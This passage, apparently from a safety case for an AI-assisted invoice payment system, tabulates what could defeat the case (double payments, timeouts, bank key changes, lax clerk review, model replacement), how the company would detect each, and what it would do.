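| What would defeat the case | How the company would notice | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| A double payment arises in a fourth way | The morning comparison of the ledger with the invoices | Return to simulation and revise the hazard analysis |
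| Timeouts rise from one request in 500 to one in 200 | A weekly count from the harness's log | Hold the batch until more trials support a lower limit |
| The bank changes how long it keeps keys | A monthly test that repeats an old request for one cent | Shorten the period for retries |
| The clerk stops reviewing the batches properly | A known duplicate that the company adds to the review list | Stop the next batch until someone has done the review |
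| The provider replaces the model | The harness checks the version before each batch | Repeat the simulation and parallel running |

The last of these is probably the most likely to happen within six months. The company would then have to test the new model, but it could reuse the invoices, the injected faults and the simulated bank. The clerk would process the invoices until the company finished testing.
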